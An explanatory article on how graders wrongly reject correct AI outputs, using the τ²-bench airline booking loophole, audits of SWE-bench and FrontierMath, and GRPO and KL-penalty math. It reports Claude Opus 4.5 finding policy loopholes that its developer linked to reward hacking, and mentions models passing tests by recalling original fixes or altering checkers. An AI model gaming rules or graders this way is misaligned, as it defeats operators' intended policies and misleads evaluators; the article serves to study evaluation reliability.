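# When developers mistake unexpected correct behavior for bugs and train it away

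## How a correct answer comes to be treated as a fault

Developers train a language model partly by grading each of its outputs as acceptable or not. Training then makes outputs like the accepted ones more likely and outputs like the rejected ones less likely. The grader may be an answer key, a set of software tests, another model, or a person. All of these make mistakes, and some of these mistakes are rejections of correct outputs that nobody expected, such as a valid solution missing from the answer key. A developer who trusts the grader may take the correct behavior for a bug and train it away.

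Researchers have counted many correct answers that graders reject, and have run experiments in which training suppresses rare correct answers. Documented cases in which a developer removed a correct behavior because it looked wrong are much harder to find. The example below does not include a removal, but it shows how the mistake begins.

### An airline booking

τ²-bench is a test of customer-service agents from the company Sierra. One language model plays the agent, another plays the customer, and the agent can look up and change reservations in a simulated database. The agent works under a written policy. The airline policy printed in *τ²-Bench* (2025), the paper behind the test, includes an instruction to deny any request that goes against it. For each task an answer key lists the actions a good agent would take, and the scoring software checks whether the agent left the database in the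 state those actions would have produced.

In one task, a distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wants to move his flights by two days. The policy bars changes to basic economy flights, so the answer key lists refusal as the correct response. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, instead found a way to move the flights within the policy. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, includes the model's reasoning. The model first noted the ban, then found a clause under which all reservations, "including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". It could therefore upgrade the customer to economy, at extra cost to him, and then move the flights, which the policy allows for any ticket above basic economy.

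Anthropic wrote that the benchmark "technically scored this as a failure" because nobody had anticipated the model's way of helping. Its January 2026 engineering post, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, also says that the model "failed" the evaluation as written but came up with a better solution for the user.

### Why one could still call it a fault

Anthropic was less approving of the same behavior in the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. It described the upgrade as a compliant path to "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent." It also reported a second loophole, in which the model cancelled a basic economy booking and made a new one on the desired dates, reasoning that this was not a "modification." In the launch post, Anthropic expressed the same concern more mildly, writing that in other settings a clever path around an intended constraint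 could count as reward hacking, in which a model games its rules or objectives in unintended ways.

This objection has merit. Airlines charge less for basic economy because it is inflexible. The system card mentions that the route could end with a downgrade back to the original cabin, and a supervisor would probably object if a human agent did that for a customer. In *DRIP-R*, a benchmark built on ambiguous retail policies, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) call the Opus 4.5 result "technically valid but unintended".

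But "unintended" assumes that someone had an intention on this point, and the evidence for one is mixed. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, audited the airline policy and found two defensible readings of the cabin clause. The words "without changing the flights" may be a condition, so that customers can change cabin only if they keep the same flights. Or they may mean only that a customer can change cabin without also changing flights. The policy also leaves unclear whether a ticket is still basic economy once the customer has upgraded it.

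The answer key does not settle whether the upgrade is allowed. Cao found that it requires the upgrade followed by the flight change in Task 32 of the airline set, but requires refusal in Task 45, which depends on the same policy clause. GPT-5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking each failed a trial of Task 45 because they found the upgrade route. Sierra has since revised the tasks, and its release notes for *𝜏³-Bench* mention fixes to incorrect expected actions and ambiguities, several of them contributed by Anthropic. According to Cao, though, the maintainers rewrote the customers' scripts and left the policy unchanged. One customer now asks for the upgrade outright, and the other refuses to upgrade at all. Cao would prefer to add a sentence to the policy forbidding agents to propose the upgrade unless the customer asks for it, a rule Opus 4.5 would have broken because it thought of the upgrade itself.

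So the route was correct on at least one fair reading of the text the model had, but whether it fit the author's intention is unclear. When Anthropic added a statement that the policy's purpose was to prevent any path to modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. A developer who had instead trained the behavior away would have spent compute on something that clearer instructions could fix, and might have taught the model to stop looking for legitimate options in other jobs.

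The mistake also distorted the scores. On the original airline tasks, Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model from Anthropic's separate Sonnet line, scored almost the same, at 70.1% and 70%. On a version that Anthropic corrected, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%. Anthropic chose the corrections itself, and they cover other errors besides the loopholes, so the difference shouldn't be credited entirely to creative bookings.

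### The four outcomes of grading

An output is right or wrong, and a grader accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **Output is wrong** | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

A string-matching program that expects "1/2" and rejects "0.5" makes a false rejection, and a test suite that passes a broken program makes a false acceptance. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors in training, calls these errors false negatives and false positives, respectively, and defines a rate for each. The false-rejection rate is the share of right outputs that the grader rejects, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts.

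Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other. A developer who finds a model exploiting a lax test will tighten it, and a tighter test tends to reject more valid work. False rejections are also harder to notice. Once a model has learned to exploit a false acceptance, somebody eventually sees high scores attached to bad outputs, but a false rejection looks like any of the model's many ordinary failures.

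If the grader stays the same, correct answers make up a larger share of the answers it rejects as models improve. Suppose a grader catches every wrong answer but also rejects 10% of right ones. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, the grader rejects 55 answers, and 5 of those (9%) are right. If a better model gets 90 right, the grader rejects only 19 answers, and 9 of them (47%) are right. A developer looking for bugs among the better model's rejected answers will find that almost half of them are not bugs.

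Whether an answer is right depends on the goal. Gupta and Joshi point out that designers choose what they intend to reward, and if that includes valid reasoning, accepting a correct final answer reached through flawed steps is a false acceptance. In the airline booking, the failing score was a false rejection if the goal is to follow the written policy. It was a correct rejection if the goal is to keep basic economy inflexible, in which case the defect was in the policy.

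### From base model to trained assistant

A developer's judgment enters training at several points, and a false rejection can start at most of them.

Training begins with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text from a very large collection of documents. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it correctly supplied George W. Bush, then rambled about the governor of Florida, an online gambling act and the properties of the year 2009. At this stage the developer chooses the documents, but nobody grades individual answers.

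Post-training is all the training done after the base model. It usually starts with fine-tuning on examples, in which developers collect questions with good answers and train the model to produce similar answers. Their judgment shapes the model through the examples they choose. If the people writing or filtering the examples always solve a problem one way, the model becomes less likely to use another method that works equally well, even though nobody has rejected that method.

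Next, human raters see two or more answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer, and developers train a separate model, called the reward model, to predict those choices as a numerical score. The developers choose the raters and their instructions. The reward model then scores far more answers than the raters saw, so a habit of theirs, such as a dislike of unfamiliar phrasing, affects the scores of answers that no person has looked at.

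In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model toward higher scores. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style and hard-to-quantify preferences. A rater's factual mistake and a rater's taste both reach the algorithm only as a lower score, so it adjusts the language model the same way for either.

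Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A program extracts the final answer and compares it with a key, or runs the model's code against tests. Gupta and Joshi trace the term to Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe, and credit the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making the approach popular. The check can be wrong even though it looks objective, because people built it. Gupta and Joshi attribute its errors to wrong or incomplete reference answers, the way the software extracts and compares answers, the tests or judge, and any access that lets the model alter the checker. Such access mostly leads to wrong answers being accepted, while the other problems can cause the check to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones.

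Researchers already use the airline tasks as a training signal. *SpeechGym* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a voice agent in an environment that includes the τ²-bench airline domain, and used the benchmark's unchanged scoring code as the outcome reward. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) trained on the airline tasks of the earlier τ-bench, and subtracted 0.1 from the reward whenever the agent changed the database in a way the answer key did not list. A model that tried the cabin upgrade on a task whose answer key requires refusal would lose the main reward and also receive the penalty.

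Modecrua and colleagues chose that penalty after reviewing 5,952 attempts and finding that 98.5% of the unlisted database changes occurred in failed ones. But an attempt counts as failed when the final database differs from the one in the key, and an unlisted change usually makes it differ. The statistic therefore cannot show whether the unlisted changes were bad for the customer or against the policy. Maintainers warn on Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline set that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems in grading or specification.

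Developers also judge models outside the automatic loop, by comparing versions' benchmark scores and by reading transcripts to decide what counts as a bug to fix in the next round. Anthropic read the airline transcripts, decided that the grading was at fault and sent corrections to the benchmark's maintainers. If the transcripts had been harder to read or the team busier, Anthropic could easily have decided that the model was at fault instead.

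### What the update does with a grade

A popular algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model writes a group of answers, the grader gives each one a reward, and the algorithm computes an "advantage" for each answer:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group, $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ (often 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected), "mean" and "std" are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $A_i$ is the answer's advantage. The standard deviation measures how much the rewards vary. Most implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

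Suppose a model attempts the airline task eight times. Seven attempts refuse the customer and receive a reward of 1. The eighth upgrades the cabin, moves the flights and receives 0. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each refusal gets an advantage of about +0.38 and the upgrade gets about −2.65, by far the largest in magnitude. If both responses counted as correct, all eight rewards would equal 1, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. Fan and colleagues also describe this general property of GRPO. If only the upgrade counted as correct, as in Task 32, it would get +2.65 and each refusal would get −0.38. The model behaves the same way in all three cases, so whether training encourages the upgrade, discourages it or does neither depends only on the answer key.

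Many training runs also include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting far from a reference model, normally the version from which the run started. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The training then aims to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

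where $x$ is the question, $y$ is an answer, $\pi$ is the model in training (more exactly, the probabilities it gives to each possible answer to $x$), $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, $r(x,y)$ is the reward, $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}$ is the average over answers that the model in training would write, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution has a simple form:

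$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the optimal model, and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof starts by substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective, which gives $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Training cannot affect the first term. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it equals zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are the same.

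In the ideal result, each answer's probability is its probability before training multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. For example, a question might have a common right answer, a rare right answer and some wrong ones, with rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta = 0.5$.

| Answer | Before training | Optimum if the grader accepts both right answers | Optimum if the grader rejects the rare one |
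|---|---|---|---|
| Common right answer | 30% | 71% | 76% |
| Rare right answer | 3% | 7% | 1% |
| Wrong answers | 67% | 22% | 23% |

A false rejection cuts the rare answer from 3% to 1% when it should have risen to 7%. With a weaker penalty the damage is much worse: at $\beta = 0.1$ the rejected answer falls to about one in 220,000. Actual settings vary a good deal. Modecrua and colleagues used values between 0.04 and 0.2, while Fan and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero and relied on other limits to keep the model near its starting point. (In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the standard GRPO objective carries the same penalty, with $\beta$ as its weight.)

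The middle column of the table shows that with perfect grading, the rare answer becomes more likely but stays exactly a tenth as likely as the common one. Both answers get the same multiplier, and nothing in the objective favors variety.

### Marked wrong, rarely sampled or liked less

A right answer can therefore be rare in a model's output even if no grader ever rejected it. The usual way to check for this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. If the rare answer above, at 3%, is the only correct one, pass@1 is 3%, pass@8 is 22% and pass@100 is 95%. Someone who samples once will almost certainly conclude, wrongly, that the model cannot produce the answer.

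An average over many tasks can hide large differences between them. On WebArena, a test of web-browsing agents, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 passed 65.3% of tasks when given one attempt (pass@1) and 72.4% when given four (pass@4). If every task had the same 65.3% chance of success, pass@4 would be above 98%. The small rise suggests that the model nearly always passes some tasks and almost never passes others, either because it doesn't solve them or because the grader doesn't accept its solutions.

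A correct answer can become rarer during training just because the model seldom produces it. If the model gives the answer 3% of the time, about 78% of groups of eight samples will not contain it, and GRPO can reward only what the model writes. In those groups other answers may gain probability, and since probabilities add up to one, the rare answer tends to lose it. The model's output can then concentrate on a few typical answers, which is known as mode collapse. A more lenient answer key would not prevent this.

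Drawing more samples does not help when the grader marks the correct answer wrong. Each time the model produces that answer, the grader rejects it, and the training update can make it less likely. If the grader always rejects the only correct answer, the measured pass@k stays at zero for any $k$, because pass@k counts only the answers the grader accepts. A person has to read the rejected answers to find the error.

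A reward model can also score one correct answer below another because of raters' tastes. Suppose two correct answers start out equally likely, and the reward model scores one at 1.0 and the other at 0.8. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy makes the first answer $\exp(0.2/0.1)$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the second. Neither the raters nor the reward model marked the second answer wrong, and a pass-or-fail check would accept both, so a developer watching accuracy would have no reason to notice that the second answer had mostly disappeared.

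## How often answer keys and tests reject correct answers

Until recently, few people read large numbers of rejected answers. In 2026, several organizations checked the questions, answer keys and tests in widely used benchmarks and found many more errors than earlier checks had suggested.

Most of these audits counted flawed tasks rather than false rejections, and the two counts differ because some flaws let wrong answers pass. Counting false rejections directly requires regrading failed answers by a better standard, which few audits have done. For the others, readers have to estimate the share of false rejections from the kinds of flaws the auditors found.

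### Tests written for one particular fix

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a programming benchmark whose tasks come from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a reported problem and the pull request, or proposed code change, that fixed it. The model is given the problem report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. The scoring software then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and others check that the rest of the project still works. The model fails the task if any of these tests fail.

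The tests usually come from the same pull request as the original fix. Whoever wrote them wanted to check that one fix and had no reason to allow for other solutions.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two attempts to find flawed SWE-bench tasks. In 2024, the company had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and another team rechecked every flaw the engineers reported.

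The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82. In 35.5% (about 49 tasks), the tests required code details that the problem description did not specify. In another 18.8% (about 26), they checked for extra functions that the description did not request. Another 5.1% had other problems.

One of the 49 comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user had complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are programmers' notes on what type a value should have. The user's example was a class with the parameter `a: str = None`, which the diagram was supposed to show as "a : String".

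The original programmer happened to put part of this feature in a new function called `get_annotation`. The test file starts by importing that function by name, but the name isn't in the problem description. A model that writes a working fix but gives its function another name fails the task, because Python stops with an import error while loading the test file and never checks the diagrams.

A task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, shows the other common flaw. Its description covers only one bug, in which a function for solving equations of the form $x^n = a \bmod p$ leaves out the solution $x = 0$ when $p$ divides $a$. The original pull request fixed this bug and two others, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI saw models fix the described bug and then fail the tests for the other two. These models did everything they were asked to do and were still marked wrong, though one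 can argue, as with the airline booking, about what the task's author intended.

Both flaws cause tests to reject correct submissions, and at least 54% of the audited tasks (about 75) had one or the other. OpenAI attributes 59.4% to tests that reject correct submissions, but the lower figure is safer because 59.4% includes the miscellaneous group.

The auditors picked tasks that o3 struggled with, and bad tests are one reason a model might struggle, so neither percentage applies to the full set of 500. If the other 362 tasks are all sound, 82 of the 500, or about 16%, have serious flaws. That is a lot for a set that three experts had already checked. If those 82 tasks rejected every valid solution, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%.

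Models still pass some of these tasks, but not always through skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some tasks. A test that rejects valid alternatives therefore favors models that were trained on the original solution.

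### The replacement had the same problem

At the time, OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer and more realistic coding tasks. It withdrew the advice in July 2026. The company's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. The best pass rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

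An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents explored each project's code, ran tests and examined how models had failed, repeating the work several times before a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers looked at each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so they would have missed any flaw that the filter missed.

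One broken task asks for a function that writes table-of-contents entries as text. The instructions are strict about spacing, and entries in their examples begin with one space followed by a vertical bar. The hidden tests require two spaces, so a model that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

Some broken tasks have tests that cover too little of the requested feature, so incomplete fixes pass. This was the problem the engineers named most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks, while the agent review put it at 4.1%, about 30 tasks. The other categories are overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions, which mostly lead to correct answers being rejected. On these figures, between 72% and 85% of the broken tasks have flaws that mainly cause false rejections, though the range is approximate because the engineers often gave a task more than one label.

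Models can also pass some broken tasks. If they failed every task that the agent review called broken, the highest possible score would be 72.6%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed more than a quarter of the broken tasks. Lenient tests explain some of these passes. In other cases, a model may have guessed or remembered the unstated detail. Finding that 30% of tasks are broken therefore doesn't mean that 30% of correct answers are rejected.

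### Wrong keys in research mathematics

Math problems with one definite answer should be easier to grade than code, because they leave no room for disputes about function names. FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred original problems, most of them unpublished, from the research organization Epoch AI. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, announced it as the work of more than 60 mathematicians. A script can check each answer, which is a number or other mathematical object, against a key, and the makers chose problems that a guesser would have less than a 1% chance of getting right. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, but when Besiroglu and colleagues arranged second reviews of a random sample, about 1 problem in 20 needed correction.

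Nineteen months later, the share of problems found to have errors was 42%. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, out of an original 350. Errors affected both the main set (128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3) and the harder, research-level set (19 of the 50 in Tier 4).

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It said that most of the flags seemed valid and that corrected scores would follow a full human review. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), later described the errors as "small but critical". On the corrected version, the models rank in much the same order, but all of them score higher. Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, reached 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

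The early estimate was so low partly because the reviewers had a very hard job. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days, and a slip in the twentieth step of a solution is easy to miss. Models could not help much at the time, because none of them solved more than 2% of the problems. A model that can solve most of them is far more useful for finding mistakes in the keys. The two figures are also not strictly comparable, since the first came from a sample of an early version and the reviewers may have had a different threshold for an error.

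Epoch AI was still underestimating the problem in October 2025, when it analyzed how much of the benchmark current models could solve. It knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems, assumed 10% to be conservative, and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably beyond those models. The benchmark turned out to have four times as many errors as Epoch AI had assumed, so some of the problems in that 20% may have had wrong answer keys.

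Nearly all grading errors caused by a wrong key in FrontierMath must be false rejections. To get a wrong answer accepted, a model would have to make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, and the answers are too elaborate for that to happen often by chance. A misprint in the problem statement can leave a problem with no sensible answer, in which case the grader has no correct answer to reject, but it can also create a different problem that has a valid answer. The January 2026 changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* mentions a public sample problem of the second kind, which several models had correctly solved as printed.

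Two corrections in the same changelog show why an audit's method matters. For one Tier 4 problem the grader was at fault, so Epoch AI regraded the answers models had already given. Five entries had been correct: GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2. Each false rejection had lowered a score by about two percentage points, because the private set has 48 problems. For the other problem the statement was wrong, so every model that had scored above 10% had to attempt the corrected version from scratch, and only two solved it. Those two gained points, but their new answers don't show that their original answers were wrongly rejected.

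HLE-Verified is a corrected edition of Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-written questions from many academic fields. Models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on items whose question or answer key had been wrong once those errors were corrected. Where only the key changed, the gains come from answers that the old key would have rejected, but where the question changed, some of the gain may come from models getting a question they could answer. In both cases, the original scores on these items were a poor measure of what the models knew.

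### When the comparison fails

A grader can also reject a right answer when the key is correct, because it compares the two badly. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on it. The Anthropic engineering post that discussed the airline booking attributes some of the model's failures to rigid grading. For example, the grader penalized an answer of 96.12 because the key had 96.124991 and further digits.

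After all the corrections, the model's score had risen from 42% to 95%. Most of the rise came from moving the model to different agent software, the program that lets it run commands and edit files, which brought the score to 78%. Regrading added the other 17 points, so the grading accounted for about three quarters of the 22 points that the model was still missing. That share is very high, and unlike most of the figures above, it comes from rechecking answers that the grader had rejected. But it is for one model on one benchmark, after the change of agent software had already removed the more ordinary causes of failure.

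String comparison is crude, so many developers now use a language model as the judge instead, but these judges also make errors. Omni-MATH is a collection of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. Omni-MATH-2, a cleaned version, changed 647 of them (14.6%) and marked another 247 (5.6%) as unsuitable for grading against an exact answer. Five leading models then answered the 4,181 suitable problems, and two judge models, GPT-5 mini and the benchmark's existing judge, Omni-Judge, graded the same answers.

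The choice of judge changed both the models' scores and their ranking. People checked a selection of cases where the judges disagreed on sound questions and found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of them. The judges also disagreed more often on harder problems.

The 96.4% is a share of the disagreements between the two judges, not of all grades, and it includes wrong answers that Omni-Judge accepted as well as correct answers that it rejected. Comparing two judges also can't reveal mistakes that both make. The comparison does show that correcting the questions and answer keys isn't enough if the judge can't assess the mathematics correctly.

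### Why better models have more of their failures misjudged

In the earlier example of a grader that rejects 10% of right answers, the share of rejected answers that were right rose from 9% to 47% as the model improved. A general formula covers other cases. Suppose that a fraction $e$ of a benchmark's keys are wrong and that a model truly gets a fraction $a$ of the questions right. Assume that the model is no more or less likely to be right where the key is wrong, and that a wrong answer never happens to match a wrong key. The model then fails in two ways. It gives a wrong answer on a fraction $1-a$ of the questions, and it gives a right answer that meets a wrong key on a fraction $ea$. The share of its failures that are false rejections is

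$$\frac{ea}{ea + 1 - a}$$

| Model's true success rate | Share of failures that are false rejections, 5% of keys wrong | The same share, 30% of keys wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 7% |
| 50% | 5% | 23% |
| 80% | 17% | 55% |
| 95% | 49% | 85% |
| 99% | 83% | 97% |

Half of the answers marked wrong are actually correct once the share of correct answers, $a$, reaches $1/(1+e)$, where $e$ is the share of answer keys that are wrong. That threshold is about 95% when 5% of keys are wrong and 77% when 30% are.

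On FrontierMath, a stronger model's failures can be much more likely to be correct answers rejected by wrong keys. In November 2024 the best model scored under 2%. Even if 42% of the keys had been wrong, its true success rate would have been at most about 3.4%, and fewer than 2 in 100 of its failures would have been false rejections. A reviewer would have had to read nearly 70 failed answers to expect to find one. For a model with a true success rate of 87%, like Claude Fable 5 on the corrected Tiers 1–3, about 74% of the failures on the old keys would have been false rejections. These figures overstate false rejections because they treat every flawed problem as having a wrong key, but the difference between the two models would remain under any reasonable correction.

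The independence assumption is doubtful too. Hard problems are harder to write keys for, and the Omni-MATH-2 judges disagreed more often on them. If wrong keys are concentrated among hard problems, a weak model will fail most of those problems, so few of its failures will be false rejections. A stronger model will solve more of them and be marked wrong. The share of failures that are false rejections would then start lower than the formula predicts and rise more steeply as models improve.

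### Graders are often too lenient as well

There is also a good deal of evidence that tests accept inadequate answers. METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, asked open-source maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to judge AI-written patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The maintainers would have refused many of them. This suggests that the benchmark's main problem is that it makes models look better than they are.

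METR also assumed that the tests rejected few good patches. An audit found flaws that cause such rejections in more than half the tasks it covered, but it covered only the 138 tasks that were difficult for o3. On the other 362, o3 succeeded consistently, so the tests for those tasks must accept at least some solutions. METR's assumption may therefore be reasonable for most of the benchmark and badly wrong for the difficult part. If it is wrong there, METR's finding about the patches that passed still stands, but an estimate of how much of the models' total work is acceptable would have to go up.

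The two also use different standards. OpenAI asked whether a submission worked as described, while a maintainer also considers whether the code is readable and fits the project. A working patch that no maintainer would accept is a false acceptance by METR's standard if the tests pass it, and a false rejection by OpenAI's if they fail it for using the wrong function name. Neither organization is mistaken, but subtracting one's numbers from the other's would not give a net error.

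Competitive programming offers a cleaner example of lenient tests, since only a program's output counts. On the contest site Codeforces, users can submit inputs that break solutions that passed the original tests, and the site adds every successful input to the final test set. Gabor points out in *Every Benchmark is Broken* that one benchmark by olympiad medalists used a different test set without these cases, which lets some incorrect solutions pass. Gabor also used a language model to audit Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a command line. Two of the 15 tasks the model rated low were false alarms, so AI auditors can also mistake a sound task for a broken one.

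Whether a grader more often rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones depends on the kind of grader. A numerical key with exact matching almost never accepts a wrong answer, so its errors are nearly all false rejections. Software tests make both errors, because they can check for things the task did not require and overlook things that it did. A single benchmark can also make both, and its overall score may be about right even when many of its individual grades are wrong. Those wrong grades can still mislead a developer who uses individual failures to decide what to fix.

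### From benchmarks to training

All of these figures describe benchmarks, and a benchmark score does not by itself change a model. When a correct answer is rejected on FrontierMath, the model looks weaker than it is but keeps the ability that the grader missed. This can still matter a great deal, because OpenAI uses evaluation results in decisions about safety and deployment. The error affects training only if a similar grader supplies the reward.

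There is reason to expect similar graders to reject correct answers during training too. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) relies on the same kinds of grader, and researchers have already used the airline benchmark's scoring code as a reward. Training sets may well be more flawed than benchmarks. Three experts reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified, yet dozens of flawed tasks remained. According to OpenAI, catching them took several large rounds of human labeling. Few developers could afford that for a training set with tens of thousands of tasks.

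But the 30% and 42% figures don't apply directly to training. Training tasks are often easier than benchmark tasks, and wrong keys seem to be more common among hard problems. A developer can also drop any task that no attempt passes, which removes many of the worst cases. Even if such a task stays in, a group of attempts that all fail provides no learning signal under GRPO.

Flawed tasks affect training only when models sometimes pass them. If one attempt in eight happens to name its function `get_annotation`, only that attempt earns a reward, and the update makes the other seven less likely even though their code may work just as well.

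## What training does with a correct answer marked wrong

Suppose a model answers a math problem eight times. Three answers are correct and use the usual method, one is correct but uses an unusual method, and four are wrong. If the grader marks all eight correctly, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. Under GRPO, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1, so the update makes both methods more likely.

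If the grader rejects the unusual answer and marks the other seven properly, the advantages change for the whole group.

| Answer | Number | Advantage if graded properly | Advantage if the grader rejects the unusual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, usual method | 3 | +1 | +1.29 |
| Correct, unusual method | 1 | +1 | −0.77 |
| Wrong | 4 | −1 | −0.77 |

The update now discourages the unusual answer as much as the wrong ones. The usual method gains more than it should, because it has become the only way to earn a reward. One group of eight answers has little effect on a model, so the damage depends on whether the grader repeats the mistake when the unusual method comes up again.

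### When errors fall at random

In the noise model that Gupta and Joshi set out, the chance of a grading error depends only on whether the answer is truly correct, and its method, wording and format make no difference. Let $r^*$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward that the grader gives. The average reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

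where $\rho^+$ is the false-acceptance rate and $\rho^-$ is the false-rejection rate. If a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, wrong answers earn 0.05 on average and correct ones 0.80. The gap between them is 0.75, when with a perfect grader it would be 1.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the constant $\rho^+$ and leaves the true signal multiplied by $J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, known as Youden's index. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the signal again without changing its direction. As long as $J$ is positive, correct answers earn more reward than wrong ones on average, so training moves in the right direction, but with a weaker signal.

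Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how $J$ affects a whole training run. When $J$ is positive, wrong answers disappear, and noise mostly affects how long that takes. When $J$ is zero, the model learns nothing, and when it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. Their experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise showed the predicted change at $J=0$. False acceptances lowered the score more than false rejections did, though. According to Gupta and Joshi, at $J=0.3$ the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without noise.

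Some models tolerate a surprising amount of noise. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues, who reversed the rewards on 40% of questions while training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, even though $J$ was still 0.4. In another of the surveyed studies, by El Mansouri and colleagues, random errors lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

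El Mansouri and colleagues used a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, which partly explains the larger losses. With a KL penalty, the best achievable model depends on the size of the reward gap between correct and wrong answers. Noise shrinks that gap by the factor $J$, and more training cannot make up for this. The prediction that noise only delays learning applies to training without the penalty.

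Rad and colleagues treat the total probability of wrong answers separately from the competition among correct ones, and $J$ governs only the first. Training can therefore eliminate wrong answers as the theory predicts and still eliminate one kind of correct answer, including an unusual one.

### When errors follow the form of the answer

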